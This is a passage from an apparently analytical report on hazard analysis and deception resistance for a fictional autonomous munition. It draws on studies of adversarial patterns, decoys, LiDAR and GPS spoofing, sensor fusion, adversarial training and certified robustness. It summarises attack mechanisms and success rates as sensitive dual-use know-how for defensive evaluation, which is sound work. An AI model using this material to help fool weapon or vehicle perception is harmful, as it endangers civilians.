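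The teams listed the same four losses in different orders. Blue put loss of life first, followed by equipment, the mission and sensitive information. Red put sensitive information first, then the mission, life and equipment. They also identified largely the same hazards, including collisions, false or missed detections, leaked data and the capture of a drone, but Blue missed one that Red found, which was a drone becoming uncontrollable.

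Red proposed 21 attacks, with these results:

| Assessment | Number of attacks |
|---|---|
| Relevant to Blue's system | 20 |
| Not anticipated by Blue | 11 |
| Successful | 3 |
| Partly successful | 7 |
| Unsuccessful | 11 |

Many of the attacks didn't target the vision model. Red proposed draining the drones' batteries, flooding the operator with alerts, and making two drones investigate something at the same time. It also listed a collision with a building in bad weather, which could happen without an enemy.

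Walsh and colleagues describe three attacks in detail. All three aim to cause the same unsafe control action, in which a drone gives no alert even though an unidentified person is present.

In one attack, intruders dressed as friendly troops. Blue had planned to identify its own people with AprilTags, printed markers that a camera can read, and the attack failed. In another, intruders wore adversarial patterns to hide from the vision model. Blue had considered training the model on such patterns and processing the images to weaken them, but nobody could tell without a practical test whether this would work. In the third, the drones would leave their route to investigate anything ambiguous, so Red created ambiguous signs in one place to draw a drone away from intruders in another. Blue had no defence, and the attack succeeded.

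The third attack is probably the most instructive for a weapon, because it doesn't require any false classifications. The drone behaves as its designers intended and investigates something that deserves investigation, so the vision model would get a perfect score on a test.

Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks. Blue anticipated ten of the 21 attacks, but no other team tried the same task with a different method, so the exercise can't show how much STPA-Sec helped. The totals also don't show whether the attacks Blue anticipated were the ones that failed. The number of successes can't be read as a success rate for real attacks, because some outcomes still depended on practical tests.

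It was also a single exercise on one unarmed system. Published applications to weapons are limited. Carter and colleagues discuss an armed drone in only a few sentences, and their full analysis is of an unarmed reconnaissance drone. Harguess (2025), in *Hazard Analysis of Military AI Systems Using STPA-Sec*, studied a decision-support system, which advises people but doesn't fire anything itself.

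### What a control diagram can leave out

Torkildson and colleagues found a gap in STPA-Sec when they analysed the ReVolt, a three-metre scale model of an autonomous cargo ship. After applying STPA and then STPA-Sec to it, they added five established techniques for finding security threats, one at a time, and counted what each contributed.

| Added technique | New threats |
|---|---|
| Data flow diagram (a map of where information enters, travels and is stored) | 5 |
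| Misuse cases (ways in which someone could abuse each function) | 2 |
| Attack tree (a goal broken down into the ways of reaching it) | 1 |
| Business-process model | 1 |
| Model of social relationships and services | 0 |

Most of the threats found with the data flow diagram involved missing encryption between components. Analysts who look only at control loops can easily overlook these, because an eavesdropper doesn't change any command.

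Such a leak from the munition could help an enemy prepare a later attack. If the munition transmits its camera picture and class shares without encryption, an enemy could intercept them and learn which disguises lower the share for "armoured vehicle". The interception itself would put nobody in immediate danger. The analysts would think of leaks when considering L3, the loss of the software to the enemy, only if they read it broadly enough to include what the software transmits.

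Torkildson and colleagues then repeated the analysis with security first. They drew a fuller data flow diagram, which included links that had no direct role in steering, such as a 4G connection. They also identified four groups of messages that needed encryption. They recommend a security analysis both before and after the safety analysis.

The recommendation is sensible, but the evidence for it is modest. The project had already studied the same boat, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The paper also claims that starting with security reveals more safety risks, but its examples are requirements for secure communication, and a breach of any of them might lead to an unsafe control action.

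### Starting from the neural network

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) starts with the weaknesses of the software instead of the losses. It combines two car-industry procedures, the hazard analysis in ISO 26262 and the threat analysis in ISO/SAE 21434, and applies them to neural networks that interpret camera images.

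Both procedures start from the same description of the system. The safety analysts then identify its functions and ask how each could fail, while the security analysts identify the assets to protect, such as the sensor data and the network's outputs. Each group describes its hazards or threats and rates them by its own scheme. The analysts can then compare the resulting safety goals with the decisions about how to treat the security risks.

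Pavlitska and colleagues applied these steps to five weaknesses of neural networks. The networks may fail on unfamiliar scenes, need too much computing time, work in ways people cannot understand, produce physically implausible outputs, or change their outputs after small alterations to the input. They rated five of nine threat scenarios as high risk, all involving unfamiliar scenes or altered inputs. Both weaknesses can also cause accidents.

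The safety and security analyses also differed in some ways. The researchers considered implausible outputs a fairly small safety problem but a larger security problem, since an attacker could exploit the lack of a plausibility check. Missing explanations don't directly cause a crash, but they make faults harder to find and can help an attacker go unnoticed.

The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, as they acknowledge, and do not come from incident data or a panel of experts. For instance, they rated poisoning of training data as highly feasible because they considered it easy to inject images. That may be true for a carmaker that collects pictures from many sources, but the claim would need separate evidence for a military developer with a closed archive.

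Two features would also need to change for a weapon. First, the hazard rating depends partly on whether a driver could regain control. Nobody can regain control of a munition that is out of radio contact, so this factor would be the same for every hazard. Second, the analysis covers only camera-based perception, so it would miss the earlier case in which a spoofed position led the munition to attack a correctly classified friendly vehicle. In STPA, that case appears under H1, whichever component caused it. The workflow has the advantage of showing developers which weaknesses of the network to look for, whereas STPA gives little guidance on this.

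### From scenarios to simulation

An STPA scenario describes how a deception could lead to a loss, but not whether the deception would work. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses a simulator to test the scenarios. Its example is a car that brakes automatically when its radar, cameras or laser sensor detects an obstacle.

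They defined five safety constraints, one of which requires the car to brake in time when an object is close ahead. From these they derived 21 unsafe control actions and 15 hazard scenarios. They then collected known attacks on the three kinds of sensor, sorted them into 11 types by effect, and matched them to the causes in the hazard scenarios, which produced 102 attack scenarios. For example, "braking fails because of a sensor failure" became one scenario with a jammed radar and another with an adversarial pattern in front of the camera.

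The simulator contains both the true positions of all objects and the positions the sensors report. It calculates a braking command from each set, and a difference between the two commands shows that a false reading has changed the car's action. The same comparison would be valuable for the munition, because its log in the spoofed-position case contained only reported values and so looked entirely lawful. A simulator that ran the engagement rule again with the true position would get "don't attack" and expose the error.

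In the published examples, an attacker jammed the simulated car's radar as the car approached a pedestrian who stepped out from behind parked vehicles. The car crashed more often when the jammer was stronger or closer. In one comparison, the car hit the pedestrian when it relied on radar alone but stopped safely when it also used the camera.

Another test varied how often the software had to detect an object before accepting it as real. Under jamming, the car crashed less often when it required two detections in two attempts than when it required nine in 12, although it sometimes braked too soon. The test method is more applicable to weapons than these settings, which shouldn't be carried over. Waiting for more evidence may cause a car to hit someone, but it usually delays a munition's attack.

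The simulator has had little validation. Shimizu and colleagues consider it validated because stronger and closer jamming had more effect, as expected. That is a reasonable first check, but a simulator could pass it and still be badly wrong about the distance at which jamming begins to matter. The published examples all use radar jamming, so they don't test how well the simulator represents the other attacks.

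### Size, imagination and likelihood

One objection to joint analysis is that it quickly becomes unmanageable. Shimizu and colleagues went from 15 hazard scenarios to 102 attack scenarios for a single braking function. Their simulator supports 278 variations of standard traffic situations. Running every attack scenario in each variation would take 28,356 simulations, even without varying the attacker's strength or position.

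Leveson and Thomas reply that analysts should begin with a coarse description and add detail only where it matters. They suggest no more than about seven to ten hazards. Grouping also helps with unsafe control actions. Suppose the analysts distinguish four kinds of object in front of the munition (enemy armour, friendly armour, lorry or ambulance), and whether the object is inside the area, whether the time is still running and whether the operator has sent a recall. That makes

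4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

situations, or 128 entries when they check each for the four kinds of error. But only one of the 32 permits an attack, and a single rule covers the other 31: don't attack if any condition fails. The number of causes is harder to reduce, because a disguise and a spoofed position need different tests even when they lead to the same wrong command.

A more serious objection is that the result depends on the analysts' imagination. Leveson and Thomas describe the four kinds of unsafe control action as provably complete, but there is no such guarantee for the causes. Analysts could fill in the whole table and still not think of the tank crew whose disguise endangers an ambulance. The handbook reports that in every comparison made, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and more. But Leveson developed STPA, and even if the claim is right, the method could still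 miss scenarios that the older methods also missed.

In the 2026 exercise, Blue had anticipated ten of Red's 21 attacks, or 48 per cent, which gives a rough idea of the size of the gap. If Red's attacks were a fair sample of all possible attacks, Blue would have anticipated about half of the total. The true share may well be lower, because teams that use the same method are likely to think of the same attacks.

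The best response is to bring in people who think differently. The exercise used an opposing team for this, and the boat study used a different kind of diagram. Carter and colleagues brought together two commanders, two designers and an analyst to discuss the reconnaissance drone. The group learned that the mission could survive the loss of satellite navigation, because another navigation system would take over, but not the loss of video. Carter and colleagues therefore gave top priority to the integrity of the video. An analyst working alone might have concentrated on navigation, where attacks are better known.

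The remaining objection is that STPA doesn't measure likelihood. A developer with a limited budget can't repair everything, and the Pentagon's directive calls for keeping unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", which is hard to demonstrate without some estimate of how often they occur.

Leveson and Thomas answer that early estimates do more harm than good. Nobody can know the probability of a hazard before the detailed design exists, and software doesn't wear out at a measurable rate as a metal part does. They have seen project teams dismiss hazards as extremely unlikely despite plausible ways for them to occur. They also cite an aircraft battery maker that calculated its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they lead to, which would put the ambulance ahead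 of the escaped tank.

That ranking doesn't help a developer choose between two scenarios that both kill civilians. Simulation and trials can help by measuring how often the munition attacks wrongly in each scenario, but they can't measure how often an enemy will create that scenario. If the munition attacks a half-covered ambulance half the time, the developer should fix the fault without waiting for an estimate of how often someone will cover one.

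## Checking one sensor against another

To guard against an opponent deceiving the munition's camera, a developer could require the radar to confirm whatever the camera reports. If the opponent deceives only the camera, the two sensors should disagree, and the software can detect this. Researchers have tested this idea mainly on self-driving cars. It works fairly well against crude attacks but much less well against attackers who have planned for the second sensor.

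### Redundancy and diversity

*Redundancy* means using several sensors of one kind, such as two thermal cameras. If one breaks, the other still works, but fog can blind both. *Diversity* means using sensors that depend on different physics, such as a camera and a radar. Fog affects radar much less than it affects a camera.

Redundant sensors can expose some attacks. *AD²* (2026) describes an attack detector for cars that compares pictures from cameras with overlapping views, and also compares successive pictures. If someone tampers with one camera's picture, it no longer matches those from neighbouring cameras. But a lorry with a plywood turret looks much the same to every camera pointed at it, so comparing their pictures doesn't expose the decoy.

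Using different kinds of sensors helps when a deception affects only one kind. In experiments from *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), mirrors made a car's laser sensor detect objects that weren't there. A thermal camera pointed at the same spot recorded only the background temperature, which revealed the false detection.

Sensors can check each other only on things that both of them measure. If the camera software labels an ambulance "armoured vehicle", the munition's radar won't reveal the mistake, because it captures little of a vehicle's shape and detects a large metal object in either case. To catch the mistake, the munition would need a second sensor that can distinguish an ambulance from an armoured vehicle.

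Checking one sensor against another also depends on when the software combines their data. In *late fusion*, it detects objects separately for each sensor and then matches the results, so there are separate results to compare. In *early fusion*, it merges raw or lightly processed data before detecting objects. This produces only one result, so the developer has to add a separate comparison to find out whether the sensors disagreed.

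### The case for fusion as a defence

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, set out the usual argument. As long as an attacker can't deceive every sensor at once, some fusion algorithm could rely on the unaffected sensor and get the right answer. That may be true, but it doesn't follow that the algorithm in a particular weapon will do so. The argument needs three premises:

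1. The opponent can't affect both sensors.
2. Deceiving one sensor causes a disagreement that the software detects.
3. The fusion rule doesn't let the deceived sensor decide the result.

Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on car perception and found that only seven covered attacks on fused systems. They also found that researchers who exposed a weakness in one sensor often recommended fusion as the remedy without testing it.

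Fusion stops some attacks. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, first tested a crude attack that added a false car to the laser data without accounting for what the camera recorded. Against three of the four fusion algorithms, the attack generally succeeded in less than 5 per cent of cases. The fourth accepted the false car more often, but nearly 40 per cent of its detections were false even without an attack.

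### Deceiving both sensors

Cao and colleagues challenged the first premise with a single physical object. An object's shape affects both a laser sensor's measurements and a camera's image, so altering the shape can influence both. They designed altered versions of three kinds of object, including a traffic cone that looked slightly worn, and tested them on the fusion software of two open-source driving systems, using 100 recorded road scenes for each kind. The software missed the objects more than 90 per cent of the time. In a driving simulator, the car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

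The physical evidence is more limited. A printed object escaped detection by a real laser sensor in 107 of 108 frames, but the test with both sensors used a miniature set-up, and the attack succeeded 85 to 90 per cent of the time. The researchers also had full knowledge of the fusion software. The success rate averaged about 75 per cent when they tested the objects on fusion algorithms they had not designed them for.

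Reshaping a tank is harder than printing a cone, so these figures are weak evidence about hiding tanks. They do disprove the general claim that two sensors relying on different physics can't be deceived at once. *MEC-Patch* (2026) reports a similar result for visible-light and infrared cameras, a more likely pair for a weapon. The heat a surface radiates depends on its material as well as its temperature, so one covering can alter both images.

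An opponent could also send each sensor its own false signal. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, inserted matching false objects into the camera and laser data of 400 recorded scenes and deceived a perception model in 85.5 per cent of attempts. They simulated the sensors' output and built no attack hardware, so the figure measures how often the software accepts matching false data, not how often an attacker could produce such data.

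### Deception without disagreement

Hallyburton and colleagues' main attack challenged the second premise. It affected only the laser sensor, yet the laser data still matched the camera image. A single camera records an object's direction but not its distance. If the attacker places a false laser object in the same direction as a real car, the camera's image of the car appears to confirm it, and the software may combine that image with the false distance.

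The researchers simulated more than 75 million cases. Nearly every real car 15 to 40 metres away could be used to create a false object, whichever algorithm they tested. They counted a car as vulnerable if any one of many variations worked, so this isn't the success rate of a single attempt. In a physical demonstration, the attacker's equipment and the victim's sensor were both stationary, so the demonstration didn't show that the attack works against a moving sensor.

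Even when both sensors measure the same quantity, the software must distinguish deception from ordinary error. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, describe a common test for this in navigation software. Applied to two distance readings, it divides the square of the gap d by the sum of the squared uncertainties:

d² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

A result above 3.84 raises an alarm. If the errors follow a normal distribution, two correct readings cause a false alarm about once in 20 comparisons.

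In the earlier fusion example, the camera placed a vehicle at 100 metres and the radar placed it at 140, each with an uncertainty of 10 metres. The test gives 1,600 / 200 = 8, which sets off the alarm. A gap of 25 metres gives only about 3.1, so an opponent who shifts one reading by that much avoids the alarm and moves the combined estimate by 12.5 metres. If dust doubles both uncertainties, even the 40-metre gap gives only 2 and does not set off the alarm.

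### When one sensor decides

A weapon may carry two sensors and still depend almost entirely on one. Suppose a munition with a better radar gets a share for "armoured vehicle" from each sensor and gives the camera nine tenths of the weight. An ambulance with a deceptive pattern gets 0.95 from the camera and 0.10 from the radar. The combined share is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865

which is well above a threshold of 0.6. The radar was right, but its low weight made it almost irrelevant.

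Trained models can develop a similar imbalance. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, disturbed one sensor at a time in recorded driving data and measured the effect on five models. For one object detector, the mildest of three levels of vertical motion blur in the camera pictures cut accuracy by about 20 per cent, while removing 70 per cent of the radar points cut it by less than 3 per cent.

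Zhou and colleagues explain that in these camera-radar detectors, the camera usually proposes objects and the software keeps only the radar readings that match them. False radar echoes therefore do little harm. But the same design probably means the radar can't correct a deceived camera, so resistance to radar attacks isn't necessarily a strength. The researchers measured the loss of accuracy but didn't test whether an attacker could make the detector assign a particular false label.

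Giving the camera less influence may not be enough to protect a model that combines camera and laser data. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) presents an attack on such models through the camera, although the laser sensor contributes more to their results. In *Sensor Adversarial Traits* (2021), Park, Liu and colleagues also altered only the camera images to make a camera–laser model miss real objects and detect false ones.

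A sensor's influence can also change from moment to moment. Shen and colleagues studied car navigation software that combines satellite navigation, inertial sensors and a laser sensor that matches the surroundings to a map. In simplified form, the software gives each new position reading the weight

K = P / (P + R)

where P is the squared uncertainty of its current estimate and R is that of the reading. If P is 1 and R is 4, the reading gets a weight of 0.2. If P rises to 16, the weight rises to 0.8, so a false reading does most damage when the software is already unsure of its position.

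Fusion usually limited the effect of false satellite signals. In 71 per cent of the worst cases, they moved the position estimate by less than 50 centimetres, too little to take the car off the road. Occasionally, though, they pulled the estimate so far off that the software began rejecting correct laser readings, because the alarm test compares each reading with the current estimate.

### From cars to weapons

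None of these experiments involved a weapon, and their success rates shouldn't be applied to one. Khan, Islam and Hasan left drones out of their review because drones often have very different and sometimes simpler sensing, and rely heavily on satellite and inertial navigation. The fictional munition has no laser sensor, and it views vehicles from the air. But the three premises apply to any weapon that relies on fusion to resist deception.

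Cars and weapons also differ in which error is more dangerous. A car that misses an obstacle may hit it, so it's usually safer to brake if either sensor reports one. A munition that detects a false target may kill someone, so it's safer to require both sensors to confirm a target. Suppose an opponent can deceive each sensor in 20 per cent of attempts, independently of the other.

| Rule | False target accepted | Real target hidden |
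|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 36% | 4% |
| Both sensors must confirm | 4% | 36% |

Because the second rule requires both sensors to agree, a tank crew has to deceive only one of them to avoid attack, while someone who wants the munition to attack an ambulance has to deceive both. The tank crew therefore doesn't need Cao and colleagues' method of hiding an object from two sensors at once. Khan and Hasan's result is more worrying for civilians, because matching false data can satisfy the rule.

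### Other ways to check a report

Developers can add checks that don't depend on a second view of the target. Each stops some attacks and misses others.

| Check | Attack it can stop | Attack it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency over time | A false vehicle that appears for one frame | A false vehicle that moves realistically for several seconds |
| Physical plausibility | A laser phantom that gives off no heat | A heated inflatable tank |
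| Inertial navigation | A sudden false jump in position | A slow false drift |
| Authentication of navigation signals | A counterfeit signal | A genuine signal that someone has recorded and replayed |
| Authentication of friendly replies | An enemy vehicle imitating a friendly one | A genuine reply that the software attaches to the wrong vehicle |

*Consistency over time* can be checked because real vehicles don't appear from nowhere or jump between places. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) reports a check that detected 98 per cent of false cars in laser data. The paper leaves for future work the problem of false objects that persist over successive frames. Hallyburton and colleagues simulated a persistent false object against their own tracking software, which accepted eight of ten false detections and predicted a collision.

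*Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) concerns cars that share sensor data. Existing checks missed attacks that sent false data about places the receiving car's own sensors couldn't see. A new check, which accumulated evidence over time and across several cars, rejected more than 90 per cent of these attacks. The same researchers designed the attack and the check, so the figure doesn't show how well the check would work against an attacker who had studied it.

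Engineers also use such checks to catch ordinary errors. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes monitors that flag an object if it keeps appearing and disappearing. But real objects can also produce inconsistent reports, and a check that discarded every object with a changing label would have discarded the pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Several sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the software never settled on one label, according to *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022).

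*Physical plausibility* checks test whether a detected object behaves like a solid one. One check on laser data looks for echoes from behind the object, which a solid object should block. Another looks for the shadow, an area without echoes, that a solid object should cast. Hallyburton and colleagues tested both on four fusion algorithms. The blocked-light check missed more than 99 per cent of their attacks. The shadow check missed between 58 and 91 per cent, and it wrongly discarded at least 64 per cent of real objects. The original code wasn't available, so the researchers rebuilt both checks, and the originals may perform better.

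The blocked-light check also created a weakness. An attacker could add false echoes behind a real car to make the software treat the car as a phantom and discard it. A munition with a similar check might lose track of an ambulance beside its target. Developers therefore need to test whether an opponent can make a check discard real objects, as well as whether it catches false ones.

*Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (2025) proposes a broader plausibility check, based on the relations between objects in a scene. If the munition labels an object an armoured vehicle but the object is among stretchers and hospital tents, the label might need further checking. But an opponent can arrange the surroundings too, for instance by adding tracks in the mud behind an inflatable tank.

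*Inertial navigation* calculates the weapon's position from its own measured acceleration and rotation. It needs no outside signal, so navigation jamming and spoofing don't affect it directly, but its errors grow. A constant acceleration error b produces a position error of

½ × b × t²

after time t. With an error of 0.01 metres per second squared, that is 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten. The check would expose a sudden jump of three kilometres. Ten minutes after the last reliable position, though, it couldn't distinguish a false drift of one kilometre from its own error.

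Inertial sensors can also be attacked, so they and other sensors may need to be checked against each other. Bulusu describes an experiment in which a single tone made a drone's gyroscope vibrate and report false rotation, which destabilised the drone. *Securing Autonomy for Contested World*, a set of slides by Pajic from Duke University, presents a system that detects attacks on a drone's inertial sensors and restores stable flight using others, such as the compass and rotor-speed sensors.

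### Finding the false source

When two sensors disagree, the software can infer that at least one is wrong, but not which. A third source can show which one is wrong if only one has been deceived. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) describes a network that looks for the source that disagrees with the others and shifts weight away from it. If an opponent deceives two of the three sources in the same way, the source that disagrees will be the correct one.

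Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, apply a related idea to vehicles and roadside sensors that share data. Their software estimates how far to trust each source by comparing its reports with what that source should have been able to detect. It accounts for obstructions, so a sensor doesn't lose trust for missing something hidden behind a wall. In simulation, the software removed 94 per cent of the error caused by attacks.

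A group of munitions could use the same approach to identify one with a false position. It wouldn't expose a good decoy, because every munition would accurately report what its sensors detected and none would be trusted less.

### What authentication proves

An authenticated message carries a code that only someone with the right secret key can produce. The receiver checks the code and rejects counterfeits. Shen and colleagues say civilian GPS spoofing persists because this authentication is missing. Hallyburton and Pajic point out that authentication doesn't stop an attacker who already has valid keys, as an enemy might after capturing a working radio.

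Authentication also does not stop an opponent from replaying genuine satellite signals, but the delay can reveal the replay. Signals recorded three kilometres away and rebroadcast to the munition arrive at least ten microseconds late. The munition could detect this with a sufficiently accurate clock, but a clock that gains or loses one part in ten million would be off by 60 microseconds after ten minutes, too much to detect a ten-microsecond delay.

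Friend-identification systems can use a similar code to check a vehicle's reply to a challenge. The weapon sends a random number, and a friendly vehicle uses its secret key to calculate the reply. Because the number changes each time, a recording of an old reply won't work. A correct reply proves that something with the key answered, but the software still has to decide which object that was. If a friendly lorry answers while an enemy tank is parked beside it, the software may attach the reply to the tank and spare it. If two friendly vehicles are close together and only one has a working transmitter, the software may treat the other as an enemy.

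A missing reply proves even less. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, a friendly aircraft that hadn't replied. A civilian ambulance can't reply either, because it has no military key. So although friend identification can protect a commander's own forces, it can't distinguish that ambulance from an enemy tank.

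## The trade-off between resisting deception and performing the mission

Checking a sensor's report protects an ambulance only if the munition holds its fire when the check fails, but the target it spares may be a tank. Other defences also have drawbacks. A classifier that resists altered images tends to make more mistakes with ordinary ones, and extra computing takes time and power. Some of these drawbacks hinder the mission, and they can also harm civilians.

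### What a higher threshold buys

The simplest defence is to raise the decision threshold, which reduces false targets but increases missed ones. Some ambulances get a higher share for "armoured vehicle" than some tanks do, so no threshold accepts every tank and rejects every ambulance.

Suppose the munition encounters 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are targets. An opponent has altered 20 of the other 950 to resemble targets. The table compares two thresholds using invented acceptance rates. The results are averages, so they include fractions of vehicles.

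| Vehicles | Accepted at the lower threshold | Accepted at the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50 targets | 95%, or 47.5 | 80%, or 40 |
| 930 unaltered others | 1%, or 9.3 | 0.2%, or 1.9 |
| 20 altered others | 60%, or 12 | 30%, or 6 |
| All wrong acceptances | 21.3 | 7.9 |

With the lower threshold, the system finds nearly every target, but almost a third of the vehicles it accepts are the wrong ones. Raising the threshold prevents about 13 of these errors but lets 7.5 more targets escape, and about one in six acceptances is still wrong. The higher threshold is the better choice if the commander considers a wrongful attack more than about half as bad as an escaped target (7.5 / 13.4 = 0.56).

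Raising the threshold also reduces accidental errors more than those caused by deception. It cuts wrong acceptances of unaltered vehicles by four fifths, but of altered vehicles by only half. Altered vehicles make up just 2 per cent of the 950 vehicles but account for 56 per cent of the errors at the lower threshold and 76 per cent at the higher one. The opponent could cancel the improvement by altering 65 vehicles instead of 20, which would bring the errors back to about 21.

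How much harm these errors cause depends on what the opponent altered. Attacking six empty plywood decoys wastes six munitions, while attacking six lorries with people inside may kill dozens. The threshold can't distinguish between these cases, and changing it only exchanges one kind of error for another. To reduce both, the developer needs a classifier that gives altered vehicles lower shares.

### Training on altered pictures

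Adversarial training is the most widely studied way to build such a classifier. Ordinary training adjusts a model until its average error on the training pictures is small. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, explain that adversarial training instead minimises the average of

max L(f(x + δ), y), with δ in S

Here L measures how wrong the model's answer is, and S is again the set of changes the attacker can make. For each training picture, the software searches S for the change that most misleads the current model. It then adjusts the model towards the correct label for the altered picture, and repeats this many times.

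*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked pictures from 3.5 to 45.8 per cent but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent. These figures are for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, such as ships, dogs and lorries.

Researchers often report how well a hardened model performs but not how well the same network would have performed with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides this comparison for 186 published models. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and ImageNet is much larger, with 1,000. The last column compares each model with an ordinarily trained model of the same or a closely related design.

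| Test | Models | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, weaker attack | 20 | 92% | 76% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, stronger attack | 98 | 87% | 53% | 7.6 points |
| ImageNet | 30 | 73% | 47% | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 38 | 67% | 32% | 17.5 points |

About half of the comparisons use a related design because nobody has published a figure for the exact design. With exact matches only, the average losses range from 4 to 14 points. Two models outperformed their ordinary counterparts by 0.4 points each. The most robust ImageNet model reached 78.8 per cent on ordinary pictures and 62.1 per cent under attack, while the best ordinary model of any design reached 91 per cent on ordinary pictures.

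Training a model to resist stronger attacks can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs without making it much harder to deceive. In an experiment from *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), training against a stronger attack cut one model's accuracy on ordinary inputs from 82.1 to 77.6 per cent and raised its accuracy under a standard set of attacks by only 0.2 percentage points.

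A loss of ordinary accuracy can kill people even when no enemy is present. Suppose adversarial training changes the munition's acceptance rates at the lower threshold to 90 per cent of targets, 1.8 per cent of unaltered others and 20 per cent of altered ones. It then accepts 45 targets and about 20.7 wrong vehicles, compared with 21.3 wrong vehicles before. The number of wrong acceptances has hardly changed, but most now involve unaltered vehicles. On a road with no altered vehicles, the hardened classifier would wrongly accept 17.1 vehicles and the ordinary one 9.5. In this example, hardening reduces wrong acceptances only if the opponent alters at least 19 vehicles, so the choice depends on a guess about how many the opponent will alter.

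The published figures count every mistake equally, so developers can't tell from them whether a hardened model mistakes more lorries for tanks or more tanks for lorries. The figures also come mostly from tests that make small changes to every pixel, so a developer could accept the full loss of accuracy and still get little protection against a repainted vehicle.

### Proof within a limit

Adversarial training offers no guarantee, because a better attack may still find a change that fools the model. Certified robustness provides a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no change up to a given size (the radius) can alter the label the model gives a particular picture. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes two main ways to obtain a certificate.

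One is to design the network so that its scores can't change quickly. If "armoured vehicle" leads by a margin m, and the lead can shrink by at most K for each unit of change in the picture, the label is safe within a radius of

m / K

With a lead of 0.5 and a K of 1, no change smaller than 0.5 can alter the label.

The radius measures the total change to the picture, as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in it. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1. Changing all 10,000 pixels in the munition's box by only 1 per cent of their range is also a change of 1. Covering a quarter of the box with something that changes those pixels by half their range is a change of 25.

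Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that a model labels correctly and for which the proof also holds. Hu and colleagues claim the best results so far for this kind of network. Their largest model, with two billion adjustable values, labels 57.0 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly and has a certified accuracy of 41.2 per cent at a radius of 0.14. A separate model, trained for a radius of 1, labels 41.0 per cent correctly and has a certified accuracy of 22.4 per cent. That certified accuracy is a clear improvement on the 14.2 per cent of an earlier network of the same kind, but it is still far below the accuracy of ordinary models on ordinary pictures.

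The other approach is randomized smoothing. The software adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most frequent label. *Position* (2025), whose full title denies that certified robustness yet implies security, gives the radius as

r = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, a is a cautious estimate of the share of copies with the winning label, and b is the same for the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.5 and the shares are 90 and 10 per cent, the radius is 0.64. Doubling the noise would double the radius if the shares stayed the same, but they usually don't, because noisier pictures are harder to classify. The estimates come from a sample of copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

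For a weapon, the main limitation of a certificate is that it proves the label is stable, not that it is correct. Researchers calculating certified accuracy can discard stable mistakes because they know the correct labels, which a munition in flight does not have. If its classifier has firmly mistaken an unusual ambulance for an armoured vehicle, the certificate will show that small changes to the input wouldn't alter that label. A convincing inflatable tank might also be labelled a real tank with a strong certificate.

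Even a sound label doesn't guarantee a safe action. In *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) propose calculating every output the perception network could give for a bounded change in its input, and then every state the machine could reach as a result. For the munition, this might mean requiring every possible position of the vehicle to lie inside the authorised area. They used a much simpler perception example, a small network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even, and tested the two calculations separately because the method was not yet efficient enough to combine them.

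### Whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in an invented task, a classifier must lose some accuracy to resist deception. Each example has one strong feature, which indicates the right class 95 per cent of the time, and many weak features, each right only slightly more often than wrong. By averaging enough weak features, a classifier can be right more than 99 per cent of the time. But an opponent who shifts every weak feature a little can make the average indicate the wrong class, while a shift of that size hardly affects the strong feature.

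In the munition's terms, the strong feature might be a visible gun barrel, and the weak ones might be faint differences in warmth. An ambulance without a barrel whose warmth pattern an opponent has shifted then looks exactly like a real tank whose barrel is out of sight. A classifier that gets such tanks right has to get those ambulances wrong. Since the strong feature is right 19 times as often as it is wrong, the result is

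accuracy under attack ≤ 19 × ordinary error rate

A classifier that is right 99 per cent of the time on ordinary examples can be right at most 19 per cent of the time under attack. If its accuracy on ordinary examples is 96 per cent, that limit rises to 76 per cent. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95 per cent of the time, with or without an attack. More training data would not help, because the two kinds of example are indistinguishable.

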